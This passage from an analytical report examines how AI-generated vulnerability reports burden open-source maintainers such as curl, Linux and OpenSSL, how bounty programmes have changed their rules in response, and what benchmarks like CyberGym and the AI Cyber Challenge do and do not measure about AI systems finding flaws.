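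The definition can't explain the whole difference, however. The firms also confirmed 62.4% of their sample as high or critical severity, and nearly all flaws that serious should count as vulnerabilities under curl's rules too. That share is still far above 11%.

The severity of the findings probably explains most of it. A finding rated high or critical is usually still a vulnerability after a reviewer lowers its rating by one level. At curl, 44 of the 45 findings started at the lowest level, so lowering their rating at all meant they no longer counted as vulnerabilities. The other started at medium. The team lowered 41 of the 45 ratings, including the medium one, and left four unchanged.

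The batch also lacked the best finding, the HTTP/2 flaw, because Anthropic had reported it seven weeks earlier. Including it would raise curl's confirmation rate only to 13% (6 of 46), even though it mattered more to users than the other five confirmed flaws together. The rate counts a possible remote takeover the same as a flaw that hardly anyone could trigger.

curl is also unusually well-searched code. Fuzzers, paid auditors and several AI tools had gone through it before OSS Scanner did. AISLE, which sells such scans, told SecurityWeek that curl's easy bugs are long gone and that what remains sits in old protocols and easily forgotten code paths. By the base-rate argument, a scanner of the same quality should do worse there than in the average project. Most of the projects in Anthropic's sample had probably had far less scrutiny, though Anthropic does not publish the results per project.

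Finally, the two groups of judges differ in their interests as well as their knowledge of the software. Maintainers have to do the work that follows each acceptance, so an overloaded team has a reason to reject reports. Stenberg says he aims to decline more of them, arguing that the flaws do not hurt real users. The 11% therefore reflects curl's policy in November 2026 as well as the quality of the findings, and the same team might have accepted more of them a year earlier.

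Outsiders could measure how much the verdicts depend on who judges the reports. All 45 reports are public, so one of Anthropic's reviewing firms could rate them by its usual method without knowing the curl team's verdicts.

### Stenberg's case against ignoring AI reports

Some opponents of AI tell Stenberg to ignore these reports. He replied in *ignore the slop* (2026) that he cannot, and that doing so would not help. The reports describe real problems and sometimes vulnerabilities, which endanger users no matter who or what found them. He no longer calls the reports slop, because they are usually accurate, though much too wordy. He accepts that people may object to AI, but argues that pretending a proven vulnerability does not exist would betray curl's users.

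No law requires an open-source project to fix its flaws. But leaving them unfixed could damage curl's reputation, and some of its developers, including Stenberg, sell support contracts that require them to fix flaws and provide secure releases.

The team has discussed dismissing only the low-severity reports. The CVE system makes that difficult because a finder can appeal, and if curl refuses to assign a CVE number to a real vulnerability, another organisation can assign one.

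In February 2026, a finder disputed curl's refusal to assign a CVE to a bug that the project called "lower than LOW". The bug could make curl accept the wrong certificate for a host name that begins with a dot. Such names are not valid on the public internet, and an attack would mostly require access to the local network or machine. curl fixed the bug, but the finder appealed the refusal to MITRE, the organisation that decides such disputes. MITRE asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June, and got much the same answer each time. It agreed with curl on 24 June, more than four months after the dispute began.

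Stenberg resists such CVEs because most of the work they create falls on other people. There are around thirty billion installations of curl, so every new CVE means that security teams all over the world have to check and update their systems, even if the flaw could never have hurt anyone.

Many reported vulnerabilities do pass review, and Stenberg kept raising his forecast for 2026, from close to 50 in April to at least 60 in May and more than 70 in June. He counted nine vulnerabilities fixed in the September release and 22 in the October release. Adding the 18 fixed in June and the 13 still waiting as of 24 October gives 62.

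Nearly every report now involves AI, so these vulnerabilities are strong evidence for his claim that a project ignoring AI reports would leave real flaws in its code. They are weaker evidence that those flaws would have harmed users. Nearly all were of low or medium severity, and SecurityWeek noted around the time of the June release that nobody had publicly reported a successful attack using any flaw in curl. However, attackers do not announce their successes, and they can also use the tools that found these flaws.

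## How projects and bounty programmes limit incoming reports

curl's workload kept growing after the slop had gone, because finders can now produce accurate reports almost as cheaply as bad ones. LeadDev describes a growing asymmetry across open source, in which automated tools make reports trivial to send while checking them remains slow manual work. The finder may earn a reward, and the recipient pays for the checking.

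Google's Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program has paid for flaws in the company's open-source projects since August 2022. Rewards run from $100 to $31,337, according to Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. The cheap scan by Contrast Security cost about nine cents per finding. A finder who sent off findings at that price would break even if one in about 1,100 earned the smallest reward. At half an hour and $36 each, Google would spend about $40,000 checking those 1,100 reports. (The finder's side of the sum leaves out the time needed to write and send them, but a model can do much of that too.)

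Even an honest finder who trusts the model has little reason to spend an afternoon checking a claim that the recipient will check for free.

### How a queue of correct reports grows

Suppose a security team can assess 40 reports a month but receives 70. The backlog grows by 30 a month and reaches 360 after a year, when a new report has to wait nine months to be assessed. This calculation is the same however many reports are wrong, but correct reports make the backlog grow faster if the same people also have to write the fixes.

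Delays begin before the team reaches its limit, because reports arrive irregularly and some take much longer than others. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with random arrivals and random assessment times, the average time from arrival to verdict is

time in months = 1 / (reports the team can assess per month − reports that arrive per month)

| Reports per month, for a team that can assess 40 | Time to a verdict |
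|---|---|
| 9 | 1 day on average |
| 36 | about a week on average |
| 39 | a month on average |
| 70 | no stable average; 9 months for a report that arrives after a year |

If a team can check 40 reports a month, an increase from 36 to 39 incoming reports a month makes the average wait four times as long. A filter introduced late is also slow to clear the backlog. If the team received 70 reports a month for a year and a filter then halved that to 35, the backlog would shrink by only five reports a month and take six years to clear.

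### Overload at Linux, OpenSSL and Google

The table's figures of 9 and 70 come from OpenSSL, whose team told Infosecurity Magazine in August 2026 that the encryption library's security inbox had gone from around nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. The count includes questions as well as claimed flaws, and the team's real capacity is unknown. According to the developer post *AI bug bounty in 2026*, Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, has given two to eight unbudgeted hours as an example of the time a report can take. If all 70 messages took that long, they would require 140 to 560 hours a month, or roughly one to three and a half full-time people.

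Much of the extra work at the Linux kernel comes from duplicate reports, which can be accurate but add nothing new. Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator and lead developer, wrote on 17 May 2026 that AI reports had made the private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", with different people using the same tools to find the same flaws. LinuxBot reposted his complaint in *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4* that people on the list spent all their time forwarding reports or replying that the flaw had been fixed a week or a month before.

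The kernel project has since taken the more drastic step of ending support for older network drivers because of false AI-generated bug reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*. Removing a driver ends the reports about it and eliminates any real flaws in it, but people who still own the hardware lose support for it.

Google's open-source programme stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities on 1 October 2026. In a statement that Poireault quotes, Google blamed "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid". Google still assesses reports it received before that date and accepts reports of supply-chain flaws, such as weaknesses in how a project builds and distributes its code. It plans to redesign the programme and give an update in the first quarter of 2027.

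Google did not say how many reports it received or define "valid", so "just a bug" reports may be among the invalid ones. Google's description is closer to curl's experience in 2025 than in 2026. Rewards could be one reason, since curl no longer pays any. Submissions to Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, more than quadrupled within three weeks in March, and most were false positives or low-quality AI findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

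### Requiring a working proof of concept

GitHub tightened the rules for its bounty programme in May 2026. Finders must now send a working proof of concept that demonstrates a concrete security impact. GitHub's *Raising the bar* calls a report incomplete if it says a flaw "could lead to" harm without showing that it does. Finders may use AI, but they must check its output before submitting.

Requiring finders to submit a working attack works well against fabricated reports, because triagers cannot reproduce a crash in a function that does not exist. Finders who have to run the attack first will also discover many false findings themselves. The rule is unfair to finders whose flaw is real but hard to trigger. In the PoC-Gym tests, the AI agents failed to produce a program that reached the flaw for 8 of 20 real vulnerabilities.

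Requiring a working proof doesn't filter out duplicates, because ten people who find the same flaw with the same tool can all send one. A script can group crashes by stack trace, but a flaw in a program's login rules produces no stack trace to compare, so somebody has to read those reports. Trivial flaws also pass, at least if the rule requires only a working test. All 45 findings that curl received from OSS Scanner came with a test program that reproduced the behaviour, and 36 were "just a bug".

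GitHub tries to exclude trivial flaws by requiring proof of impact, but a demonstration does not establish who is responsible for the harm. Git, the version-control program that GitHub is built on, can run small scripts called hooks when someone checks out a repository. A finder could prepare a malicious repository and show that it runs code on the victim's computer. GitHub does not count this as a vulnerability, because the user chose to trust the repository. GitHub lists several cases of this kind, along with a set of ineligible findings, such as missing security headers without a demonstrated attack. Finders who report an ineligible finding lose reputation on HackerOne.

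Two programmes kept having trouble after they asked for better proof. GitHub's *Next chapter*, which announced further restrictions for reports sent from 27 July, said the queue was still growing. Google had announced in March that it would require stronger evidence for certain tiers of its open-source programme, such as a crash reproduced in OSS-Fuzz or a patch that the project had already accepted. The Google statement quoted in CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) sets a standard of proof and does not mention a ban, although the article reported the change as a ban on AI-generated submissions. Just over six months later, Google paused the programme.

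The rules may still have helped in both cases, since the queues might have grown faster without them and Google's rule covered only some tiers. Neither company has published the number of reports before and after its change, which would be the obvious way to check whether the rules worked.

### Reputation and limits on submissions

GitHub's July changes focus on who sends a report. Finders need a minimum HackerOne score, which is based on how their earlier reports turned out. Those below the minimum get up to four initial submissions to establish a record. GitHub also created a permanent invitation-only tier with faster responses and much higher rewards.

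| Severity | Public programme | Invitation-only tier |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A finder can qualify for the upper tier with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low ones. The last option weakens GitHub's claim that finders will earn more "by submitting better" and not by submitting more, since someone with a good scanner could qualify by collecting minor flaws.

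The limit mainly stops people who repeatedly send bad reports. It is much weaker against people who open new accounts, as people banned by curl did. Fifty new accounts could still send four reports each, and those 200 reports would take about 100 hours to triage at half an hour each. An honest newcomer has four chances to learn what GitHub regards as a security boundary.

Shubham Shah, an experienced finder and co-founder of the security company Assetnote, says organisations now take far longer to review and act on legitimate reports, despite the AI filters and extra controls bounty platforms have added. In Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, he says he can't see himself continuing to send original research to programmes that treat him like someone with no credibility. If enough experienced finders leave, the share of good reports falls, and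 each good report waits behind more bad ones.

A separate queue for proven finders addresses his complaint but adds no capacity. In the example above, suppose 15 of the 70 monthly reports come from proven finders, and the team reads those first and answers them quickly. The team then has time for only 25 of the other 55, so the backlog still grows by 30 a month and now consists entirely of reports from people without a record. Some of those reports will be serious, but the team can't tell which without reading them.

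A refundable deposit would change the finder's incentives more directly. Suppose a valid report earns $2,000, and a finder sends unchecked reports of which 1% are valid. The finder earns an average of $20 per report, so forfeiting a deposit of a little over $20 for each invalid one would make sending them unprofitable. A careful finder who is right half the time would lose about $10 per report on average, compared with $1,000 in expected rewards. But a deposit would shut out people who can't pay it, and a programme that keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to reject reports. The programme would also have to decide whether to refund finders whose reports are correct but duplicate earlier ones.

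### Smaller rewards, or none

Ending curl's bounty kept the number of reports down only briefly, so many finders evidently have other reasons to report vulnerabilities, such as being credited with a CVE or advertising a product.

Google reduced its standard rewards for flaws in the Chrome browser. Its reason, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million*, was that AI tools make it easy to write detailed reports of little value. A complete chain of exploits against Chrome still earns up to $250,000, SecurityWeek reports. Google is moving money towards difficult attacks without cutting its total spending. It paid finders a record $17.1 million across its programmes in 2025 and expects to pay more in 2026.

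Chrome's team also now prefers short reports with "only a reproducer and the necessary artifacts", according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. A long explanation used to be evidence that the finder had understood the flaw, but a model can write one about anything, so the triager gains little from reading it.

GitHub no longer pays for reports that lead to a small improvement in the code or documentation but don't show a significant security impact. It gives those finders branded merchandise instead. This removes the cash reward for low-impact findings that a proof-of-concept rule lets through, but it also makes payment depend more on the triager's judgement of impact, so finders will dispute that judgement more often.

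Cutting rewards does the most harm to independent finders who live on them, and it cannot make flaws cheaper to fix. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws found in widely used open-source software, paused new submissions in 2026 because of an influx of AI-assisted research. According to *AI bug bounty in 2026*, repairing flaws has replaced finding them as the slow step, but bounty programmes don't pay for repairs.

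### Asking for a patch

Torvalds told people who find bugs with AI to read the documentation, write a patch and "add some real value" to what the AI did. A correct patch saves the maintainer work, and a finder who has written and tested one should understand the flaw better than someone who has copied a model's report. Google's Chrome programme gives extra consideration to reports that suggest a fix. While its open-source programme is paused, Google recommends its Patch Rewards Program instead.

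A strict rule requiring a patch with each report would turn away some excellent finders who know how to break a program but not how its developers would want to repair it. A bounty programme that accepts only patches the project has already merged also moves the checking to the project's maintainers, who must review each patch before the finder can claim the reward.

Models can write patches as easily as reports. A Linux Foundation survey published in October 2026 asked maintainers about pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, rather than vulnerability reports. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) reports that maintainers estimated that 25% of the pull requests they receive are low-quality AI submissions. The estimate was 31% among maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors, and 64% of this group said that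 AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer.

The survey covered 234 contributors and maintainers, according to *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). It also asked whether contributions had increased, whether projects had rules for AI, how carefully contributors checked AI-written code and how much time the tools saved. Anyone in the target group could take part, whether or not they used AI, and the Linux Foundation's *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development* offered participants a discount on training courses. People with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to answer.

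The 25% and 31% are estimates from memory, not counts of pull requests. The results for large projects also rest on only part of the sample. If 60 of the 234 people maintained large projects, the 64% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Even so, the answers give good reason to doubt that requiring a patch would keep out people who send whatever the model produces. Of the projects with a policy on AI contributions, 76% make contributors responsible for testing and reviewing their own code, much as GitHub does for vulnerability reports.

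### Shorter embargoes

A finder and a project usually agree on an embargo, a period in which both keep the flaw secret so that the project can fix it before attackers find out. Secrecy also causes duplicate reports, because a finder cannot search a private list for earlier reports of the same flaw.

Torvalds argued in May that bugs found with AI are practically "by definition not secret", so handling them on a private list wastes everyone's time. The kernel project added documentation on how to handle AI-assisted reports and moved them towards public channels, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. According to Elektroniktidningen, Willy Tarreau, who maintains the load balancer HAProxy, has seen the same flaw reported several days in a row and similarly considers embargoes pointless for flaws that widely available tools can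 find. The small XML library libxml2 had already stopped accepting embargoed reports in June 2025 because its maintainer could not keep up.

The value of an embargo depends on how easily other people can find the flaw. If there is a 10% chance each day that someone else finds it, the chance that it stays unknown for 90 days is 0.9⁹⁰, or about one in 13,000. At 1% a day, the chance is 40%. An embargo is therefore nearly useless for a flaw that a popular tool finds at the first attempt, but well worth keeping for one that took a specialist months to find. A maintainer with a single report doesn't know which kind it is, though a second report within days is good evidence that the flaw is easy to find. The curl project decides by severity instead, keeping only potentially high or critical flaws private.

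When reports are public, attackers can get a checked finding, often with a test program attached, without having to run a model and sort through its output. No project has published a count of duplicates before and after making reports public. By October, kernel maintainers were describing themselves as "completely overwhelmed" by the number of CVEs, according to Tom's Hardware, so handling reports in public had not made the workload manageable.

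### Paid triage by coalitions

The remedies so far reduce or rearrange the queue. The other option is to pay for more people to check reports. Heise online's *AI Slop vs. Open Source* reports that Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI have given $12.5 million for open-source security, partly to help maintainers cope with AI submissions. If all of it went to triage at $72 an hour, it would pay for about 174,000 hours, or about 43,000 reports at four hours each. That would cover the 31,600 candidates from Anthropic's models that no outside firm had reviewed by November, but not a second backlog of the same size.

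Companies and foundations announced at least five joint projects within about two months in 2026. Of these, the Linux Foundation's Akrites addresses duplicate reports most directly. It is meant to collect findings from many organisations in one place and have a shared team respond to them, so a maintainer should receive one report when ten companies find the same flaw. In July, the US government started a similar effort called Gold Eagle, which is supposed to become a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

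Athena, a coalition led by the software company Chainguard, also repairs the flaws. Members submit flaws their AI tools have found, Chainguard writes patches privately, and members receive the repaired versions before the flaws become public. Meanwhile, everyone else runs the vulnerable versions, and more than two dozen organisations may know about the flaws. The coalition says it coordinates disclosure with the original projects, but their maintainers still have to review each patch before other users can benefit.

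Chainguard's chief executive said Athena had processed over 40,000 vulnerabilities by early July, a few weeks after its launch, and that 42% of them were high or critical. He did not explain what "processed" means. Checking 40,000 findings by hand, at half an hour each, would take about 170 people three weeks, so software probably did most of the sorting, and the total may include many false positives and duplicates. The pilot by GitHub and Microsoft was much smaller, sending six projects 99 reports that people had checked, but it is easier to judge because its organisers published how many of the flaws the maintainers had fixed.

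## How checking costs decide which capability tests are run

Anyone measuring how well an AI system finds vulnerabilities has to do the same checking as maintainers. The most informative test is to let the system search current software for unknown flaws, since attackers and defenders would use it that way. But there is no list of these flaws to compare the results against, so an expert has to judge every finding. Even then, the tester learns only the system's precision, not its recall.

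To make checking easier, testers often choose tasks with known flaws. They ask a system to reproduce publicly known flaws, or they plant flaws in a program and see which ones the system finds. If they let the system search freely, they can count crashes or pay experts to judge the findings.

### Reproducing known flaws

CyberGym, the benchmark from which PAGENT's test flaws came, contains 1,507 known flaws from 188 open-source projects. In the main task, as Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, describe it, the system receives the source code from just before a repair and a short description of the flaw. It must write an input that triggers the flaw, and it can run the program and revise the input along the way. An input passes if it meets two conditions:

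1. It causes a sanitizer crash in the version from before the patch.
2. It causes no sanitizer crash in the patched version.

The score is the share of flaws for which the system produces a passing input. A script checks the inputs, so no human judgment is needed. In 2025, one run through all the tasks cost about $3,000 in model fees, or $2 per task. Wang and colleagues (not the VulAgent team) cite an estimate that a human expert needs about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. Reproducing the whole set by hand would take about 7,500 hours and cost $540,000 at $72 an hour.

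A test that requires an input to crash the vulnerable version of a program but not the patched version counts some discoveries as failures. In one set of tests, AI systems wrote 759 inputs that crashed both. Of these, 35 still crashed the latest version, and manual analysis traced them to nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. The crashes also exposed 18 incomplete patches.

In 2025, GPT-5 had the best result on CyberGym, 22% on a sample of 300 tasks. A web page of the same name, which reproduces Anthropic's results, lists 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview, with one attempt per task. The research organisation Epoch AI says Mythos 5 improved only modestly on Mythos Preview in cybersecurity benchmarks.

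A score of 83% is strong evidence that a model can turn a description of a memory error into a crash, but much weaker evidence that it could have found the flaw without the description. GPT-4.1 solved about 9% of the tasks with descriptions and 3.5% without them. The score also doesn't measure false alarms, because every task has a real flaw in it and a system that flags flaws everywhere loses no points.

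Faults in the test matter more as scores approach the maximum. People checked 300 of the descriptions and found 96% informative enough. If the same rate holds for the full set, about 60 tasks have a description that may be too vague to work from, and a model could fail those for reasons unrelated to skill.

Memorisation is also harder to rule out than it was. Wang and colleagues compared each model's results on flaws published before and after its training data ended, and found no significant difference for the four models they could test. But the newest flaw in the set dates from April 2025. For a model trained on later data, every answer may already have been public, which leaves no unseen flaws for the comparison.

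A CyberGym score also measures a whole system, not just a model. Four agent programs running the same model, GPT-4.1, had similar success rates, but together they solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best one alone. Desai and colleagues added conventional program analysis to a weak open model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and it then solved 42% of their selection of CyberGym flaws, more than agents using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

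### Finding planted flaws

Testers who plant the flaws themselves know the answers and can keep them out of the models' training data, as Microsoft did with MDASH. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the largest such test, the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025. Seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on C and Java projects containing 63 planted flaws. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the code and results.

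To claim a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or otherwise fail, as proof. The organisers ran each input themselves, 100 times by default, which caught flaws that do not show up on the first run. A proof earned one or two points, and a patch earned three to six because it saves developers more time. Systems could also earn points for assessing alerts from other tools and for correctly linking proofs, patches and alerts.

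Wrong submissions reduced a system's points. Team Atlanta, which won, gives the multiplier as

multiplier = 1 − (1 − accuracy)⁴

where accuracy is the share of correct submissions. A system that is right 90% of the time loses almost nothing, one that is right half the time loses 6%, and one that is right 40% of the time loses 13%. The penalty becomes severe only for very inaccurate systems. At the 4% precision of the hypothetical scanner described earlier, a system would lose 85% of its points. For maintainers, a source that is wrong half the time is much worse than a 6% penalty suggests, because every second report wastes their time. The penalty still affected the ranking. The team Theori lost 16.3 points and fell from second place to third.

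Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 just after the final, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per task. In their presentation of the results, the AIxCC organisers define this as the cost per successful proof, patch, assessment or bundle of linked results. They give total spending as $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues list only 590 submissions, right and wrong, after leaving out duplicates. One team had sent more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, so the $152 figure probably includes duplicates. Without duplicates, the cost is about $610 per submission, or $6,600 per planted flaw found. Neither figure includes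 the organisers' work, which took two years and involved over 100 organisations.

The 86% does measure recall, but only on these flaws, many of which can be found without AI. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 using ordinary fuzzers with no language model. The teams' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzers missed, 15 of them in tasks that showed which code had just changed. The final scores also depended heavily on reliability. Two of the leading teams largely stopped scoring partway through, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space.

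The challenge included one direct test of false alarms, in which the organisers sent out 13 alerts, 8 valid and 5 invalid, and asked the systems to tell them apart. The best team that answered all 13 got 10 right. Five invalid alerts are far too few to measure an error rate, because a system that rejected all five could still have a false positive rate of up to 45% (at 95% confidence).

### Starting from crashes that someone has already found

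Anthropic's Firefox trials needed no triage because they used flaws that had already been triaged. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic took 50 known flaws in SpiderMonkey, the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, and gave each model five attempts at each. Mythos Preview turned the crash caused by the flaw into an attack that runs code of the attacker's choice in 181 of the 250 attempts (72.4%). Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice.

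Nobody had to decide whether the 50 flaws were real, new or reachable, and an attack either works or fails, so the comparison is good evidence of a big improvement in exploitation. It cannot show whether Mythos Preview would have found the flaws, or how many false ones it would have reported alongside them.

Two other conditions narrow the claim. Anthropic removed some of Firefox's defences, including the sandbox, which confines an attacker who has taken over part of the browser. It also designed and ran the test itself, and nobody has independently repeated it. The 250 attempts are also less informative than they sound, because five attempts at the same flaw are likely to have similar outcomes. If they always had the same outcome, there would be only 50 separate results, and the margin of error would be 12 percentage points rather than 6. The difference between 181 successes and two is too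 large for either margin to explain.

### Searching freely and counting crashes

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor to CyberGym, gives the system a project's code but no description of the known flaw. The system must find a flaw, write an input that crashes the program, and patch the flaw. The patch must stop the crash without breaking the project's own tests. A last check runs the original input for the known flaw to see whether the patch stops that crash too. The table gives the results for 920 tasks, each limited to 90 minutes and, except in the last row, $10.

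| Model | Caused a crash | Also patched it | Patch also stops the known flaw's crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

GPT-5.4 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 22 percentage points if any patched crash counts as a success, but by less than two if only the known flaw counts. Shi and colleagues reasonably treat both outcomes as valid successes, because old versions of software often contain several flaws. However, an automatic test can't show how many of the other crashes are vulnerabilities and how many are "just a bug". The budget matters almost as much as the model. Without the cost limit, Opus 4.6's success rate with patches rose from 38% to 63%.

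Automatic checks are also less reliable for patches than for crashes. Zhang and colleagues had two patching tools repair the flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, then had experts read the patches that passed every automatic check. The experts rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from the other tool. Some patches only suppressed the crash, and others changed what the program did. Claude Code's fees for this test were about $120, while the manual review took one person-week, or about $2,900 at 40 hours. That cost probably explains why benchmarks leave out manual review. Shi and colleagues noticed some superficial patches in their own results but count them as successes if they pass the tests.

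In the earlier CyberGym study, Wang and colleagues had two models search the latest versions of 431 projects. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, in which manual review found 22 distinct, previously unknown vulnerabilities. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, in which review found 7. Both models' crash counts were more than double their vulnerability counts, but the two measures ranked the models in the same order. At four hours per crash, reviewing GPT-5's results would have cost about $16,000, or $730 per vulnerability.

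The overlap between the two models also gives a rough estimate of recall. GPT-5 found four of GPT-4.1's seven vulnerabilities. If the models' successes were independent, GPT-5's recall would be 4/7, or 57%, and its 22 vulnerabilities would imply a total of about 39. With a sample of only seven, the recall could be anywhere from 25% to 84%. It is probably lower than 57%, because two models are likely to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. Still, this method requires no extra work once experts have judged both sets of findings, and it is one of the few ways to estimate recall without an answer key.

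### Expert judgement in tests of 2026 models

Many of the cybersecurity figures that developers publish, including those in system cards (reports on a new model's abilities and risks), come from tests that are scored automatically. For example, Anthropic reported Mythos Preview's score on the CyberGym benchmark. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model from September 2026, scores 100% on another benchmark, ExploitBench, which would leave no room to measure whether the next model is better.

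Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos and considered finding flaws separately from exploiting them. It mentions sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. This is a fair reason to doubt claims of a unique lead, but two models that both score near the maximum on a test of known flaws may still differ a lot at finding unknown ones.

The best-documented test of a 2026 model on unknown flaws is Anthropic's scan of open-source projects, in which outside security firms judged findings that Anthropic had selected. It is the only design below that checks whether a new finding is both real and serious.

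| Design | What it measures | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws (CyberGym) | Ability to trigger a described flaw | About $2 in model fees per task in 2025 | False alarms, and discovery without a description |
| Finding planted flaws (AI Cyber Challenge) | Recall on the planted flaws | About $610 per distinct submission, plus the work of planting | Flaws unlike those that people plant |
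| Free search, scored by crashes (CyberGym-E2E) | Ability to crash and patch real code | Up to $10 in model fees per task | Whether the crashes matter, and flaws that cause no crash |
| Free search, judged by experts (Anthropic's scan) | Share of reviewed findings that are real and serious | $36 to $288 in labour per finding, at half an hour to four hours each | Findings nobody reviewed, and flaws the system did not report |

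The costs are not strictly comparable, because the first three include the search and the last covers only the judging. The last also grows with the number of findings, so a better model that reports twice as many will cost twice as much to evaluate, whereas a script can judge extra crashes for almost nothing.

### What cheap oracles leave out

Both versions of CyberGym consist of flaws that a sanitizer can detect, nearly all of them memory errors in C and C++. Wang and colleagues justify this by citing reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, in which such errors make up more than 70% of severe vulnerabilities. Those companies write browsers and operating systems, and much of that code is in C and C++. In a web shop or a payroll system written in Java or Python, a missing permission check is more likely than a memory error.

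The selection is narrower still because the flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, so a fuzzer had already found each one. The set therefore excludes memory errors that random inputs never reach. Projects that are hard to build or test are also less likely to be included. For the first 615 tasks of CyberGym-E2E, Shi and colleagues dropped about half the candidates because the description of the repair was unclear or covered unrelated problems. They dropped more because the project would not compile or lacked suitable tests.

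The AI Cyber Challenge also included 23 planted flaws in Java and flaw types such as path traversal and command injection. These were much harder for conventional tools. Plain fuzzers found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, so a test limited to C would have made them look far more capable than they are.

These tests include few flaws in a program's logic. None of them would have included curl's connection-reuse flaw from 2001, because it doesn't cause a crash. A model could get much better at finding such flaws, or not improve at all, without any change in its CyberGym score. Shi and colleagues note that their framework could work with any automatic test of success or failure, but someone has to write that test first.

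### Vulnerable and patched pairs

Testers can measure false alarms with little effort by using pairs of vulnerable and patched code, such as the 200 pairs Pinzger and colleagues used. A system gets a pair right if it reports the flaw only in the vulnerable version.

Scoring whole pairs prevents a system from doing well by always giving the same answer. If it detects a share r of the flaws and wrongly flags a share f of the patched versions, and the two kinds of error are independent, then

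share of pairs judged correctly = r × (1 − f)

A system that always reports a flaw has perfect recall and gets no pairs right. One that tosses a coin gets 25% right. A system that detects 90% of the flaws but flags 30% of the patched versions gets 63% right.

CyberGym already stores the vulnerable and patched code for each of its 1,507 flaws. If judging one version cost $2, as writing a proof of concept did in 2025, testing all the pairs would cost about $6,000 and measure the false alarm rate to within 2.5 percentage points. Having experts spend four hours judging each of 1,507 new findings would cost about $434,000.

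Checking takes little work only if it ignores everything except the repaired flaw. If the system reports something else in the patched version, the answer key can't show whether the report is correct, so an expert has to check it. False alarms are also probably more common on patched code than on ordinary code, so pairs of unpatched and patched code are better for comparing two systems than for predicting how many false reports a maintainer would receive.

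### How many findings experts need to check

To estimate precision in a free search, experts do not have to judge everything. They need a random sample, of a size that depends on the margin of error the tester will accept. For a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, the number is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / 0.05²

where p is the true precision. The tester doesn't know p in advance, so the safe choice is the value that requires the most findings, p = 0.5, which gives 385. At four hours each, judging them takes 1,540 hours and costs about $111,000. If the precision is really about 90%, 139 findings would be enough.

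The formula assumes a long list of findings. The sample can be smaller for a short list because the experts read a large part of it. The hypothetical scan with 209 findings would need a sample of 136.

Comparing two systems takes more work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% precision, a tester needs about 385 findings from each system, which take 3,080 hours in total to check. Comparing two models on CyberGym costs a few thousand dollars, which largely explains why models are often compared by their scores on known flaws but rarely by their precision on unknown ones.

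Much smaller samples can still be enough to answer practical questions. The next table shows this for two possible results, giving the range in which the true precision probably lies (at 95% confidence).

| Findings checked | Time at four hours each | Labour at $72 an hour | Range if half prove correct | Range if 90% prove correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 hours | $5,800 | 30–70% | 70–97% |
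| 40 | 160 hours | $11,500 | 35–65% | 77–96% |
| 100 | 400 hours | $28,800 | 40–60% | 83–94% |
| 385 | 1,540 hours | $111,000 | 45–55% | 87–93% |

If 18 of 20 randomly drawn findings are correct, a project can be fairly confident that most of the others are too. If only 2 of 40 are correct, the precision is almost certainly below 17%, and a small team can decide not to read the rest. Samples this small can't show that one good system is slightly better than another.

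All of this holds only if the sample is random. The tester should merge duplicates, number the remaining findings and use a computer to select the sample at random before anyone reads them. If serious findings matter most, the tester can draw a separate random sample from each severity level, but each sample must then be large enough on its own.

The experts must also account for every finding in the sample, including those they cannot settle. Suppose they check 100 findings, confirm 60, reject 25 and cannot settle 15. The precision in the sample is then between 60% and 75%. If they left out the unsettled findings, they would report 71%, and readers would not know that the most difficult findings had been excluded.

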